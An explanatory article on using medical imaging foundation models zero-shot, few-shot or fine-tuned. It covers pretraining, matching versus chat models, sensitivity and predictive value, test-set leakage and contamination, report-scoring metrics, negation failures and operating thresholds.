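# Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned use of foundation models in medical imaging, and what a clinician can trust in each

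## What medical foundation models are and the three ways to use them

A foundation model is a large model trained once on broad data and then used for many different tasks. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to Bommasani and colleagues, who used it for large, general-purpose neural networks. In medical imaging, the training data are radiographs, CT and MRI scans, pathology slides and photographs of the skin or retina, often with their accompanying reports or captions.

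For most earlier imaging AI, a developer gathered images for one task, had experts label them, and trained a model that could do only that task. The supply of labels limited this approach. The medical segmentation decathlon is a well-known collection of datasets for outlining organs and tumours, yet even there a typical dataset held a few dozen or at most a few hundred CT or MR images, according to *Deep Learning Models Connecting Images and Text* (2025), a primer for radiologists by Wu, Kulbay and colleagues.

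Most of a foundation model's training happens before it is applied to a specific task. Someone with a new clinical question can prompt the model with no examples, give it a few labelled cases, or retrain it on a small curated dataset. These three uses need different amounts of data and different access to the model, and good results from one are weak evidence of how well the others will work.

### Pretraining on images and text

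The first, broad round of training is called pretraining. In radiology, models can learn from scans and radiologists' written reports on them, which hospitals already have, so nobody has to label the scans again. When developers can't get reports, they use figures and captions from medical papers.

One way to learn from such pairs is contrastive training, the method behind CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. If a training step uses 64 images and their captions, it compares every image with every caption and adjusts both encoders so that each image's embedding moves closer to that of its own caption and away from those of the other 63. After many such steps, the embeddings of images and sentences about the same thing lie near each other in a shared space.

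The other common method is to train the model to generate the text. The model receives an image and produces a report or caption word by word, and training adjusts its weights (the numbers that turn an input into an output) so that the next attempt comes closer to what the radiologist wrote. Developers can also pretrain on images alone. *Foundation models for radiology* (De Almeida, Cerdá Alberich and colleagues, 2025) describes masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in patches removed from a scan, and a form of contrastive training in which the model learns to give the same image a similar embedding after rotation or added noise.

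The existing captions used for pretraining vary in accuracy and often describe only part of an image. A model without specialist knowledge may also fail to connect "fatty liver" with "steatosis", although radiologists use the two terms for the same finding. The range of concepts covered in pretraining matters even more. According to Wu and colleagues, a CLIP model trained on examples of "pancreas" and "T1-weighted MR image" separately may recognise a T1-weighted image of the pancreas, even if the combination never appeared in its training data. If "pancreas" never appeared, the model can at most identify the organ as neither liver nor kidney. A model trained only on abdominal CT and its reports would not generalise to CT of the head. Users can ask a foundation model about anything, but it will return an answer even when its pretraining gave it no basis for one.

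### Matching models and chat models

Vision-language models, which handle images and text together, come in two relevant forms. One is the matching model, which scores how well a sentence fits an image but does not write text. CLIP is the original, and a current medical example is MedSigLIP, which Google offers for classification and image search. Golden and Pilgrim (2025) announced MedSigLIP in *MedGemma*, alongside a family of models that write text. To classify an image with a matching model, the user writes a sentence for each possible answer and takes the one with the highest score. Because the model can only choose among these sentences, it will still rank another one highest if the true diagnosis is missing.

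A chat model takes images and instructions and writes an answer or a report. De Almeida and colleagues describe the usual design, in which a vision module turns the image into numbers, a projector converts those numbers into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the text. General chat models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini also accept medical images. The newest medical chat model is MedGemma 2. Mohta and Golden (2026) announced it on December 3 in *Introducing MedGemma 2*, for developers building clinical tools for servers or offline devices.

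The two forms are closely related. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) presents MedSigLIP as the image encoder of the first MedGemma collection, so nearly the same component can work alone as a matching model or process images for a chat model. The encoder's pretraining data for that first release included de-identified chest X-rays and images of the skin and eye, according to Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*. The next version added whole CT and MRI volumes, digitised pathology slides and comparison of chest X-rays taken at different times, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026).

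MedGemma 2 was trained on a still wider range of data, including chest X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound, retinal images, electrocardiograms and surgical video, according to *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2 可查病歷、分析醫療影像 手機也能離線執行* (2026), an article in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報). The article reports that the larger MedGemma 2 completed 86.3% of tasks on MedAgentBench, a test of multi-step work with patient records, against 81.3% for the general Gemma 4 model of the same class. It scored 72.8% on a test of clinical formulas, up from 66.2%. The article's results show that the model is better at retrieving information and calculating, but they don't measure how well it reads scans.

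### Three modes, defined by what changes

In zero-shot use, the user changes only the instruction, without supplying labelled examples of the task or updating the model's weights. For a matching model, the instruction is a set of sentences, such as "a chest radiograph with a pleural effusion" and "a chest radiograph without a pleural effusion". For a chat model, it is a question or a request for a report.

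Few-shot use adds a handful of labelled cases per class, which the user can apply in two ways. The first is to put them in the prompt as in-context examples, so that a chat model receives four or five radiographs with their correct readings before the new one. This does not change the model, and the examples do not affect the next conversation unless the user supplies them again. The second is to run the labelled images through the frozen model, collect the embeddings, and train a small add-on to tell the classes apart. The simplest add-on is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results.

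Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's own behaviour. It can update all the weights, update some of them, or train a small set of new weights inserted into the model, as in low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, as a linear probe does, but its new weights alter the computation inside the model and so change the features it extracts. A probe is added after the model and uses the existing features.

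| Mode | What the user supplies | What changes | With a hosted chat model | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | An instruction, or a sentence for each possible answer | The instruction only | Yes | Yes |
| Few-shot, in-context examples | A few labelled cases in the prompt | The prompt only | Yes | Yes, for a chat model that accepts several images |
| Few-shot, linear probe | A few labelled cases per class | A small classifier outside the model | Usually not, as it needs the model's image features | Yes |
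| Fine-tuning | A curated labelled dataset | The model's weights, or new weights inside it | Only where the vendor offers it | Yes |

The last two columns often settle the choice before anyone compares accuracy. A hosted chat model runs on its vendor's computers. A hospital can send it images and instructions if privacy rules permit, but the hospital does not hold the model's weights and often cannot retrain them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and de Almeida and colleagues point out that users with enough computing power can run such a model on their own machines without uploading patient data.

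Computing power limits which models a user can run or fine-tune. Running the larger MedGemma 2 at its standard 16-bit precision takes about 58 gigabytes of memory, which requires a data-centre graphics card, and ordinary fine-tuning takes more. The smaller version needs about 18 gigabytes, or 4 to 5 after compression, and a phone could run the compressed version.

Open weights also come with terms of use. Developers may download, adapt and host MedGemma 2 under Google's own conditions, which are stricter than the ordinary open-source licence that covers Gemma 4 (Faisal, 2026, *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet*). For the previous version, The Decoder reported in *Google's MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis* that anyone using the weights for direct diagnosis or treatment needed approval for a medical device. Google tells institutions that they must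 fine-tune MedGemma 2 for their purpose, validate it and assess its safety, and must not base a diagnosis directly on its output. Google therefore does not offer zero-shot use of the model as fit for patient care.

### "Zero-shot" in the literature

Researchers use "zero-shot" more loosely than the definition above. Wu and colleagues use it to mean identifying a concept that the training did not explicitly include, while de Almeida and colleagues use it to mean asking a model for an answer without giving it examples. A model can easily satisfy one definition without the other. A hospital that asks MedGemma about chest X-rays without giving it examples is using it zero-shot in the second sense, even though its training included chest X-rays.

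*MedZeroSeg* (Zhang, Huang and Li, 2026) uses the term "zero-shot" loosely. It presents a method for segmentation, which means outlining a structure in an image. A text prompt, such as the name of an organ, goes to BiomedCLIP, a model that matches biomedical images with text. A second technique turns the match into a heatmap of the image regions that contributed most to it. The program then draws a box around the hottest area, and the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general segmentation model, traces an outline inside the box. In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues describe this as a zero-shot setup with no domain-specific fine-tuning, but in their methods they describe fine-tuning BiomedCLIP on radiological images and captions from MedPix, a public teaching collection, with 20,292 images for training and 3,515 for validation.

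The phrase "no domain-specific fine-tuning" can be defended in one sense, because the captions contained no outlines and so BiomedCLIP did not learn segmentation from labelled examples. But the component did receive further training on medical images, which the phrase rules out. The results also list a training time per epoch (one pass through the training data) for each of the three test datasets, which is hard to reconcile with a method that trained on none of them.

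The extra training made little difference to accuracy. On cardiac MRI, the Dice score, which measures overlap between the predicted and true outlines (100% is perfect), was 65.4% with the original BiomedCLIP and 67.1% with the full method. Gains on abdominal CT and chest X-rays were similar, and all were smaller than the reported spread between runs. On chest X-rays, the zero-shot method scored 64.2%, while a conventional model with full supervision reached 97.3%. The "zero-shot" label is therefore more misleading about how the method was trained than about how well it performed. A reader who sees the term in a paper should check the methods section for any training after the original pretraining, and for what data it used.

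### Measuring whether the answers are right

To score a model one needs a reference standard, the best available determination of the truth for each case: a biopsy, say, or the agreed reading of several specialists. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model calls positive. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it calls negative. With TP for true positives, FN for false negatives, and likewise TN and FP:

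sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

Many models return a score, and the user picks an operating threshold above which a case counts as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity). The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A high AUROC does not show which threshold to use or whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that 80% of patients given an 80% probability of disease actually have it.

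None of these is the number a clinician wants with a positive result on the screen. That number is the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, and it depends on prevalence, the share of patients tested who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

For example, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity might assess 1,000 patients in a screening programme where 2% have the disease, and another 1,000 in a specialist clinic where 30% do.

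| Per 1,000 patients | 2% prevalence | 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 20 | 300 |
| True positives | 18 | 270 |
| Missed cases | 2 | 30 |
| False positives | 98 | 70 |
| Positive predictive value | 16% | 79% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.8% | 95.5% |

A positive result is right about four times in five in the clinic but only about one time in six in the screening programme, where 98 false alarms from the healthy majority far outnumber the 18 real cases. With the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.5% to make a positive result as reliable in screening as in the clinic. The negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, is higher in screening. Plain accuracy is misleading there, because a program that called every patient healthy would be right 98% of the time.

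The example also makes the model look better by holding sensitivity and specificity fixed. In practice, they can change too. De Almeida and colleagues cite work on chest X-ray models in which a change in disease prevalence between training and deployment reduced performance significantly, and other work in which patient positioning affected results at a new site.

A model's name includes none of this information. "MedGemma 2" covers a large model, a small one and a compressed build of the small one. Faisal notes that Google has published no accuracy scores for the compressed build. Developers have published more than 1,000 derivatives of the MedGemma family, and any of them may be run with a different prompt, different examples or a different threshold. Before trusting a model, a clinician therefore needs evidence about the particular version, used in a particular mode, on one task and in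 one population.

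## Fixing the clinical question and the test set before trying any mode

Before writing the first prompt, a team should decide what the model is for, how it will establish the right answers, and which cases it will keep for the final test. Otherwise, each time it chooses wording, examples or settings, it could accidentally tailor them to the test cases.

### Stating the intended use

A testable clinical question specifies the patients, the images, the person who acts on the output, the decision and the consequences of each kind of error. "Detect pneumothorax on chest X-rays" is too vague. A more specific version might have a model check frontal chest radiographs of adults in an emergency department and flag any suspected pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), so that the radiologist reads those images first. The radiologist still reads every image, so a missed case waits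 in the ordinary queue, while a false alarm delays the reading of other patients' images.

If the same model cleared patients to go home without a radiologist's reading, a miss could do far more harm, and a sensitivity good enough for sorting the queue might be unacceptable. The clinical question also determines which cases belong in the test set. Patients who already have a chest drain for a known pneumothorax don't need the flag, so finding theirs should not count in the model's favor.

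The cost of errors bears directly on the operating threshold. If a patient has probability p of disease, a positive call has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and a negative call has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. The positive call is the better choice when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

A team that considers a missed pneumothorax 19 times as bad as a false alarm should flag every image where the probability of pneumothorax is above 5%. This rule works only with calibrated probabilities, but a team without them can still use the ratio to decide how much specificity to give up for sensitivity. Before testing, the team should also write down the lowest result it would accept, since almost any figure can look acceptable once it is known.

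### Choosing the reference standard

CT shows a small pneumothorax better than a radiograph does, but most emergency patients with a chest radiograph don't get a CT. If doctors order CT mainly for patients whom the model flagged, the cases it missed go uncounted and its sensitivity looks too high. The team needs a rule for deciding whether a pneumothorax is present in every test case, flagged or not, such as using CT if one was done within a few hours of the radiograph and otherwise the agreed reading of several radiologists. Those radiologists should not see the model's output.

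The existing radiology report is the easiest reference standard to obtain, but it carries over whatever the original reader missed. Public labels can also be wrong. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) note in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* that SARTAJ, a widely used brain MRI collection, has mislabelled images of glioma, a type of brain tumour.

Expert readers also disagree, sometimes badly. In *RadRef*, Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) had two board-certified radiologists independently mark the false findings and omissions in 200 chest X-ray reports. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in error counts that reflects real differences between reports, was 0.21 for a single reader and 0.35 for the average of two. By the standard formula for averaging readers, reaching 0.75 would take about twelve readers. Counting errors in a report is harder than deciding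 whether one finding is present, so agreement on pneumothorax should be better. A team can check this by having two readers label a small pilot set before it commits to a reference standard.

### Prompts and examples chosen on the test cases

The team next divides its cases into a development set, which it may use as often as it likes, and a test set, which it does not use during development. Leakage occurs whenever information about the test cases reaches the model or the people setting it up.

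In zero-shot use, test results most often become biased through the choice of prompt. Suppose a team tries eight prompts on 50 positive cases, and each prompt has a true sensitivity of 80%. If their errors were independent, the best prompt would score about 88% on average, by luck. Prompts tend to fail on the same images, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but the best prompt's score is still biased upwards. *Jolia* (2026), which presents a matching model for CT, averages over eight prompt templates because choosing the best one inflated some models' results.

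Unequal tuning distorts comparisons between models. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared medical models with their general counterparts and found that using a single prompt optimised only for the medical model, and ignoring statistical uncertainty, made medical training look more useful than it was.

A prompt can also contain part of the answer. Some segmentation benchmarks supply each image with a caption derived from an expert's outline of the lesion. In *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts in Vision-Language Medical Image* (2026), a regression that used only the caption explained 54% to 77% of the variation in lesion area on six of seven test sets. Nobody could write such a caption for a new patient without first finding and measuring the lesion.

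In few-shot use, a team that tries several sets of examples and keeps the one with the best test score repeats the eight-prompt mistake. The team should instead choose examples from the development set by a rule fixed in advance, or draw them at random several times and report the average. *Few-Shot, Now for Real* (Silva-Rodríguez, Shakeri and colleagues, 2025) averaged over 20 random draws.

Published few-shot results may also depend on more labels than the stated number of examples. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (2026) reports that the standard protocol assumes additional labelled data, which researchers use to tune settings. Tuning on these cases does not leak test data if they are separate from the test set, but a "four-shot" result may have needed many more than four labels per class.

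Most studies also use equal numbers of examples per class, although rare diseases supply few. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues drew examples at the frequency of each class in the data, which left some classes with none. With an average of four examples per class and no extra tuning data, this lowered a linear probe's balanced accuracy (the share it got right in each class, averaged across classes) from 59.0% to 54.4%. On retinal images it fell from 60.5% to 54.4%, below the 56.8% that the same model reached zero-shot. A hospital that uses whatever cases it happens to see will probably get results closer to the lower figures.

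### Patients on both sides of the split

Fine-tuning uses far more labelled images than zero-shot or few-shot use, so a careless split between training and test sets distorts the test results more. A CT or MRI study contains many slices. If the split assigns slices at random, the model trains on some of a patient's slices and is tested on neighbouring ones.

Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured the effect of patient overlap between training and test sets using a public collection of 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 recorded patients. They fine-tuned four conventional image classifiers under two splits that matched in size and class counts, only one of which kept each patient's slices together. Balanced accuracy was 3.2 to 4.6 points higher when patients overlapped. ResNet50's rose from 93.9% to 98.2%, so its error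 rate fell by about 70% with no improvement in the model. The average gap between confidence and accuracy also shrank, from 3.2 points to 0.3, which would make the model's probabilities look far more trustworthy than they are for new patients.

A follow-up experiment could not establish why the overlap helps. Li and Oluwadare kept the test images fixed and added either other slices from the test patients or slices from different patients with the same tumour type. Only one of five planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. The overlap may help because slices from the same patient share anatomy, or because they come from the same scanner with the same settings. Splitting the data by patient guards against shared anatomy, but guarding against shared scanner and settings requires a test at another hospital.

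Removing duplicate images can still leave different slices from the same patient in both the training and test sets. Vangala and colleagues audited the Nickparvar collection, which combines several older brain MRI datasets, and found that 28.8% of its official test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. Among the 201 test images they could trace to a patient, 95.5% had another slice from that patient in training. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) used a looser criterion and found near-duplicates for 35.6% of test images in what appears to be a later version of the collection. Only 48.3% of the test images in that version had neither a verified duplicate nor a known shared patient.

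When Vangala and colleagues deleted the twins from the test set, average balanced accuracy across nine networks rose by 0.9 points. This rise does not show that the contamination was harmless, because the deletion left the patient overlap in place. The collection also had a deeper flaw, which the deletion did not fix: the images with and without tumours came from different sources. A simple classifier that used only file properties, such as image dimensions and file size, separated the two groups with 95.9% balanced accuracy, compared with 98.9% for the best network. A high score on this collection is therefore poor evidence that a model can recognise a tumour.

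A second dataset is an independent test only if it is separate from the training data. Vangala and colleagues found that 82.9% of SARTAJ is also in the Nickparvar collection, so a team that trained on Nickparvar and reported "external validation" on SARTAJ would mostly be testing on its own training images.

### Test images already used in pretraining

A hospital's test set can include images that the developer used to pretrain the model, even if the hospital writes its prompt without seeing the test images, chooses examples by a fixed rule and splits the data by patient. This overlap affects all three modes, because each starts from the same pretrained model. The risk is highest with public benchmarks.

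The clearest overlap between training and test data is in pathology. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traced patient identifiers through datasets built from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public repository that supplies most of the field's slides paired with reports. Every patient in one popular test set, WSI-VQA, also appeared in the training data of another resource, WSI-Bench, yet models trained on WSI-Bench had published "zero-shot" results on WSI-VQA. WSI-VQA's own training and test sets share no patients, but every test patient comes from a hospital that is also represented in the training set.

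To estimate the advantage, the same audit ran one published model on a benchmark that contained both overlapping and clean patients. The model scored 3.4 to 7.5 points higher on the overlapping ones. The evidence is weak because the clean subsets held only 14 to 58 questions. The largest gap comes from a clean subset where the model answered 9 of 14 questions correctly, and two of the four subsets share cases.

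Evidence of contamination in radiology benchmarks is more mixed. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) compared test images with 1.85 million figures from medical papers, a common source of pretraining data. In SLAKE-En, a set of questions about radiology images, 19.8% of images had an extremely close match by one image encoder and 4.2% by a stricter one. A check of all 20 flagged images found that at least 19 matched the same view of a different patient, and the other was ambiguous. The models also did not give the correct answers a consistently higher probability on flagged images.

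Xu and colleagues also looked for signs that models had been trained on the test questions. A model that never trained on a question file should not favour the file's published order over a shuffled one. On a public copy of another benchmark, OmniMedVQA, all five medical and general models favoured the published order, including a 4-billion-parameter MedGemma, though MedGemma's result did not survive the strictest statistical correction. An older general model, BLIP-2, showed no such preference. The copy was labelled as training data, so developers broke no rule if they used it, but its questions cannot serve as a clean test. Two other detection methods did flag BLIP-2, which has no documented training on medical questions, so a positive result from either method is weak evidence that a model was trained on the test questions.

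An outsider can rarely rule out contamination, because developers seldom publish a full list of pretraining data. A hospital can work around this by testing on recent cases from its own archive that have never been public. Leaderboards can also use private cases, on a larger scale. *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) supplemented three public chest X-ray datasets with a private test set of 10,000 studies from 67 US sites. A hospital that sends its test cases to a hosted model should also make sure that the vendor is not allowed to train on them, because that would contaminate the test for the next version.

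### How many cases the test needs

Sensitivity depends only on patients who have the disease, so the number of positive cases limits how precisely a test can measure it. If a model finds a share s of n positive cases, a good approximation to the 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

[s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For a model that finds 90% of the positives, the interval narrows slowly:

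| Positives found | 95% interval for sensitivity | Consecutive cases needed at 2% prevalence | At 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% | 2,500 | about 170 |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | 5,000 | about 330 |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% | 10,000 | about 670 |
| 450 of 500 | 87% to 92% | 25,000 | about 1,670 |

With 50 positives, the same result could come from a model that misses one case in five or one that misses one in 25. Specificity is much easier to measure at low prevalence. With the 2,450 negatives in the first row, the range around a measured specificity of 90% would be only about 89% to 91%.

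A team can reach 50 positives sooner by searching the archive for them. This is reasonable for estimating sensitivity if the search finds subtle cases as well as obvious ones, but a search of old reports finds only the cases that someone reported. The predictive values from such an enriched set do not apply in the clinic, so the team has to recalculate them at the real prevalence.

These calculations assume independent cases. Ten slices from one patient, or ten questions about one image, carry much less information than ten patients. The SLAKE-En test set has 1,061 questions but, judging by the flag rates above, only about 96 images. Li and Oluwadare correctly resampled whole patients, not slices, when they calculated their intervals.

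A hospital needs a labelled test set to establish that any of the three modes works, so zero-shot and few-shot use reduce only the number of training labels. At 2% prevalence, a test set with 50 positives takes about 2,500 consecutive cases, whichever mode is used. For a yes-or-no question, few-shot use with four examples per class adds eight labelled images. Fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled images would raise the total from roughly 2,500 to 3,500, a much smaller difference than a reader might expect from the phrase "no labels needed".

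### Scoring free-text reports

A written report, unlike a yes-or-no answer, can be partly right in many ways. Most automatic scores compare it with a reference report, which is a radiologist's report on the same image.

The oldest scores count shared words. BLEU-2, for example, measures how many pairs of neighbouring words in the generated report also occur in the reference. If the reference reads "There is a small left pleural effusion", then "There is a small right pleural effusion" matches on four of its six word pairs despite naming the wrong side. "Minor fluid in the left pleural space" is nearly equivalent to the reference but matches on only one. BERTScore makes the matching less strict by comparing embeddings instead of exact words.

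Finding-level measures compare the medical content of the generated and reference reports. RadGraph-F1 extracts findings, body parts and the relations between them from both reports and measures the overlap. GREEN uses a language model to identify and explain clinically significant errors. RadFact splits each report into single-finding phrases and uses a language model to check whether the other report supports each one. This check finds unsupported claims when applied to phrases from the generated report and omissions when applied to those from the reference. CRIMSON also accounts for how much each error matters clinically.

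Expert error counts are the standard for judging all of these scores. Schwartz and colleagues used ReXVal, a set of 50 chest X-ray studies with four candidate reports each, in which six radiologists had marked the errors. For pairs of reports on the same image, they counted how often each score rated the report with fewer errors higher. Guessing would give 50%. In a separate check on 150 studies, they compared reports from MAIRA-2, a chest X-ray reporting model, with a report that contained no findings.

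| Score | Agreed with radiologists on the better report | Preferred an empty report to MAIRA-2's |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 (word overlap) | 45.1% | 1.0% |
| BERTScore (embedding similarity) | 57.5% | 90.7% |
| RadGraph-F1 | 65.3% | 6.7% |
| RadFact | 72.6% | Not tested |
| GREEN | 73.9% | 10.7% |
| CRIMSON | 76.9% | 54.7% |

The finding-level scores are clearly better than word overlap, but they still rate the wrong report as better about a quarter of the time. RadFact did no better than chance on omissions alone. CRIMSON agreed best with the radiologists overall, yet it rated the empty report as better in more than half of the studies, so a score that does well on average can still fail badly on one kind of report. The ReXVal candidates were also real reports written for other patients. Agreement on omissions was lower on 100 model-generated reports, where GREEN matched one radiologist's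 ranking 61.0% of the time and the other's 53.4%. The radiologists matched each other only 63% to 66% of the time, which limited how well any score could do.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* that agreement also depends heavily on the dataset. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when a score and the experts rank reports identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. GREEN reached 0.45 on a set of 100 reports but only 0.18 on another of 624. On the larger set, counting the findings in the two reports reached 0.26. Longer reports leave more room for error, so a measure can track error counts without detecting any errors. Any team that reports a new score should include the count of findings as a baseline.

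Scores that rely on a language model may also change between runs. Huang and colleagues scored the same 50 pairs of reports five times. GREEN gave identical results every time, and RadFact did so for 88% of pairs. RadMatch, a newer finding-level measure, gave identical results for only 10% of pairs with its default random sampling and 82% with sampling switched off. RadFact and RadMatch ran with a different judge model from the original, so their figures apply to that set-up. Repeatable scores can still be inaccurate, as GREEN agreed poorly with experts on the larger dataset.

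None of these scores penalizes a model for missing a nodule that the radiologist also missed, because the two reports agree. Schwartz and colleagues designed RadRef to avoid this by comparing the report with findings that a vision-language model detects in the image. RadRef agreed with the ReXVal radiologists 73.1% of the time when it used the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma to detect findings, but only 43.3% with the 4-billion version. The scorer therefore needs its own validation, and a hospital testing MedGemma should not also use MedGemma to score the reports.

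Automatic scores are good enough for discarding weak prompts on the development set if the team keeps the scorer's version and settings fixed. For the final test, at least two radiologists should compare each report with the image, without knowing who or what wrote it, and count clinically significant errors separately from trivial ones.

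## Zero-shot classification with models that match images to text

A matching model can score an image on a yes-or-no question using two sentences, one for each answer, and no labelled cases. Turning the score into a decision is harder, and the best-known "zero-shot" results in radiology used labelled cases for that step.

### From two sentences to a score

Suppose the question is whether a chest radiograph shows pneumonia. The image encoder turns the radiograph into an embedding v. The text encoder turns a positive sentence ("a chest radiograph with pneumonia") and a negative one ("a chest radiograph without pneumonia") into embeddings t₊ and t₋. The program then computes the cosine similarity between the image and each sentence:

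s = (v · t) / (|v| |t|)

This is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarities of two competing sentences often differ by only a few hundredths, so the program multiplies both by a scale α, which the model learned in pretraining and which is often close to 100. A function called softmax then converts the two results into shares that add up to 1. The positive sentence's share is the score:

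score = exp(α s₊) / (exp(α s₊) + exp(α s₋)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α (s₊ − s₋)))

With a scale of 100, similarities of 0.31 and 0.28 give a score of 95% for pneumonia. If rewording the two sentences changes the similarities to 0.300 and 0.295, the score for the same image falls to 62%.

The score measures how much better one sentence fits the image than the other, not the probability of disease. Similarities of 0.06 and 0.03 would also give 95%, although neither sentence fits the image well, so even a radiograph of a foot would get a pneumonia score. The scale comes from training the model to pick the right caption out of a batch, and a scale of 50 would lower the first score from 95% to 82%. The formula does not include prevalence, and only measurement can show whether the scores are calibrated.

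The ranking of patients is more stable than their scores. Changing the scale alters every score but not the ranking, so the AUROC stays the same. Rewording the prompt can change the ranking, because the new wording may match some images better than others.

The original CLIP method compares all candidate labels with one another, which works badly when a radiograph shows several findings. If a patient had both an effusion and an enlarged heart, the total probability would be split between them. Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*, instead compared each finding with its own negation, such as "atelectasis" (partial collapse of the lung) with "no atelectasis". Their model, CheXzero, gives each finding a separate score, and the method has been used in later radiology models.

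### Choosing and averaging the sentences

Prompts should use the vocabulary of the model's training text. Tiu and colleagues warn that a prompt containing "atelectasis" may work poorly if the training reports describe the condition without using that word. A prompt can also describe only some cases of a disease. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Bigger Mean Better?*, included "a chest radiograph with upper lobe cavitary lesions" among their prompts for tuberculosis. Such lesions are typical of the disease, but many patients have no cavities.

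Averaging over several wordings makes the result depend less on any one of them. Tong and colleagues wrote five sentences per class, averaged the sentences' embeddings and rescaled the average to length 1. Other teams average the final scores, which can give a different number. In the pneumonia example, averaging the similarities from the two wordings gives 85%, while averaging the two scores gives 79%.

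Another option is to combine several prompts by vote. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) applied MedCLIP, an older matching model, to CT scans of abdominal trauma and required at least four of five prompts to agree. MedCLIP reads single images, so the study scored every slice and took the highest result for each patient. This suits an injury visible on only a few slices, but every added slice is another chance for a false alarm. If 1% of normal slices scored above the threshold independently, 87% of uninjured patients with 200 slices would be flagged. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring slices resemble each other, but a threshold chosen for single images would still be wrong for whole scans.

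Averaging or voting across prompt wordings cannot correct an error that all the wordings share. These methods also require labels when a team chooses the set of prompts by how well it performs, as *Beyond Calibration* did on its validation data.

### When the model ignores "no"

The negative sentence in the pair is often the weaker one. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) found in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* that OpenAI's CLIP barely separated the embeddings of affirmative captions from those of their negated versions. In a multiple-choice test on everyday photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption named something present, but only 3% of the time when it named something absent, compared with 25% for guessing. Larger models did no better.

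For chest X-rays, Alhamoud and colleagues first had models choose between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image shows Atelectasis", then between statements that the image did or did not show lung opacity. Performance was lower on the second task, by 15.8% for BiomedCLIP and 33.2% for CONCH. This evidence is weaker than the photograph results because the two tasks differ in more than the word "not", and because CONCH is a pathology model not built to read radiographs.

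If matching models handle negation so badly, it may seem odd that CheXzero works at all. It reached an AUROC of 0.932 for pleural effusion with little more than the word "no" separating its two prompts. The formula suggests why. When all embeddings have length 1, the gap between the similarities is

s₊ − s₋ = v · (t₊ − t₋)

The ranking therefore depends only on the direction from the negative sentence to the positive one, not on the distance between them. Radiology reports often contain phrases such as "no pleural effusion", so a model trained on them can learn a useful direction. Captions of everyday photographs rarely mention what is missing, and Alhamoud and colleagues attribute CLIP's failures to this gap in the training data.

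A confident score is not evidence that the model has accounted for the negation. Even if the two sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.999, their similarities to an image can in principle differ by as much as 0.045, which the same formula, with a scale of 100, converts to a score of 99%.

A user can avoid the word "no" by describing the alternative, such as "a normal chest radiograph". But a patient with a rib fracture and no pneumonia fits neither "normal" nor "pneumonia", and the model will still score one of them higher. Further training on negated captions helps only partly, raising CLIP's accuracy on one set of four-choice questions about photographs from 39% to 54%. Chat models also have trouble with negation. *NegVQA* (2025) found significant limitations across 20 vision-language models.

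### Setting the operating threshold

The default rule picks whichever sentence fits the image better, which is the same as using a threshold of 50%. A score of 50% means that the two sentences fit equally well, but the patient's chance of disease may not be 50%.

Without labelled cases, a team can control only how many patients it flags. If radiologists have time to read 10% of scans early, the program can put the highest-scoring 10% at the front of the queue. But the team won't know what share of the flagged patients have the disease, or how many patients with the disease it missed. To set a threshold for 90% sensitivity, the team needs the scores of patients known to have the disease, and it has to reset the threshold whenever the wording of the prompt changes.

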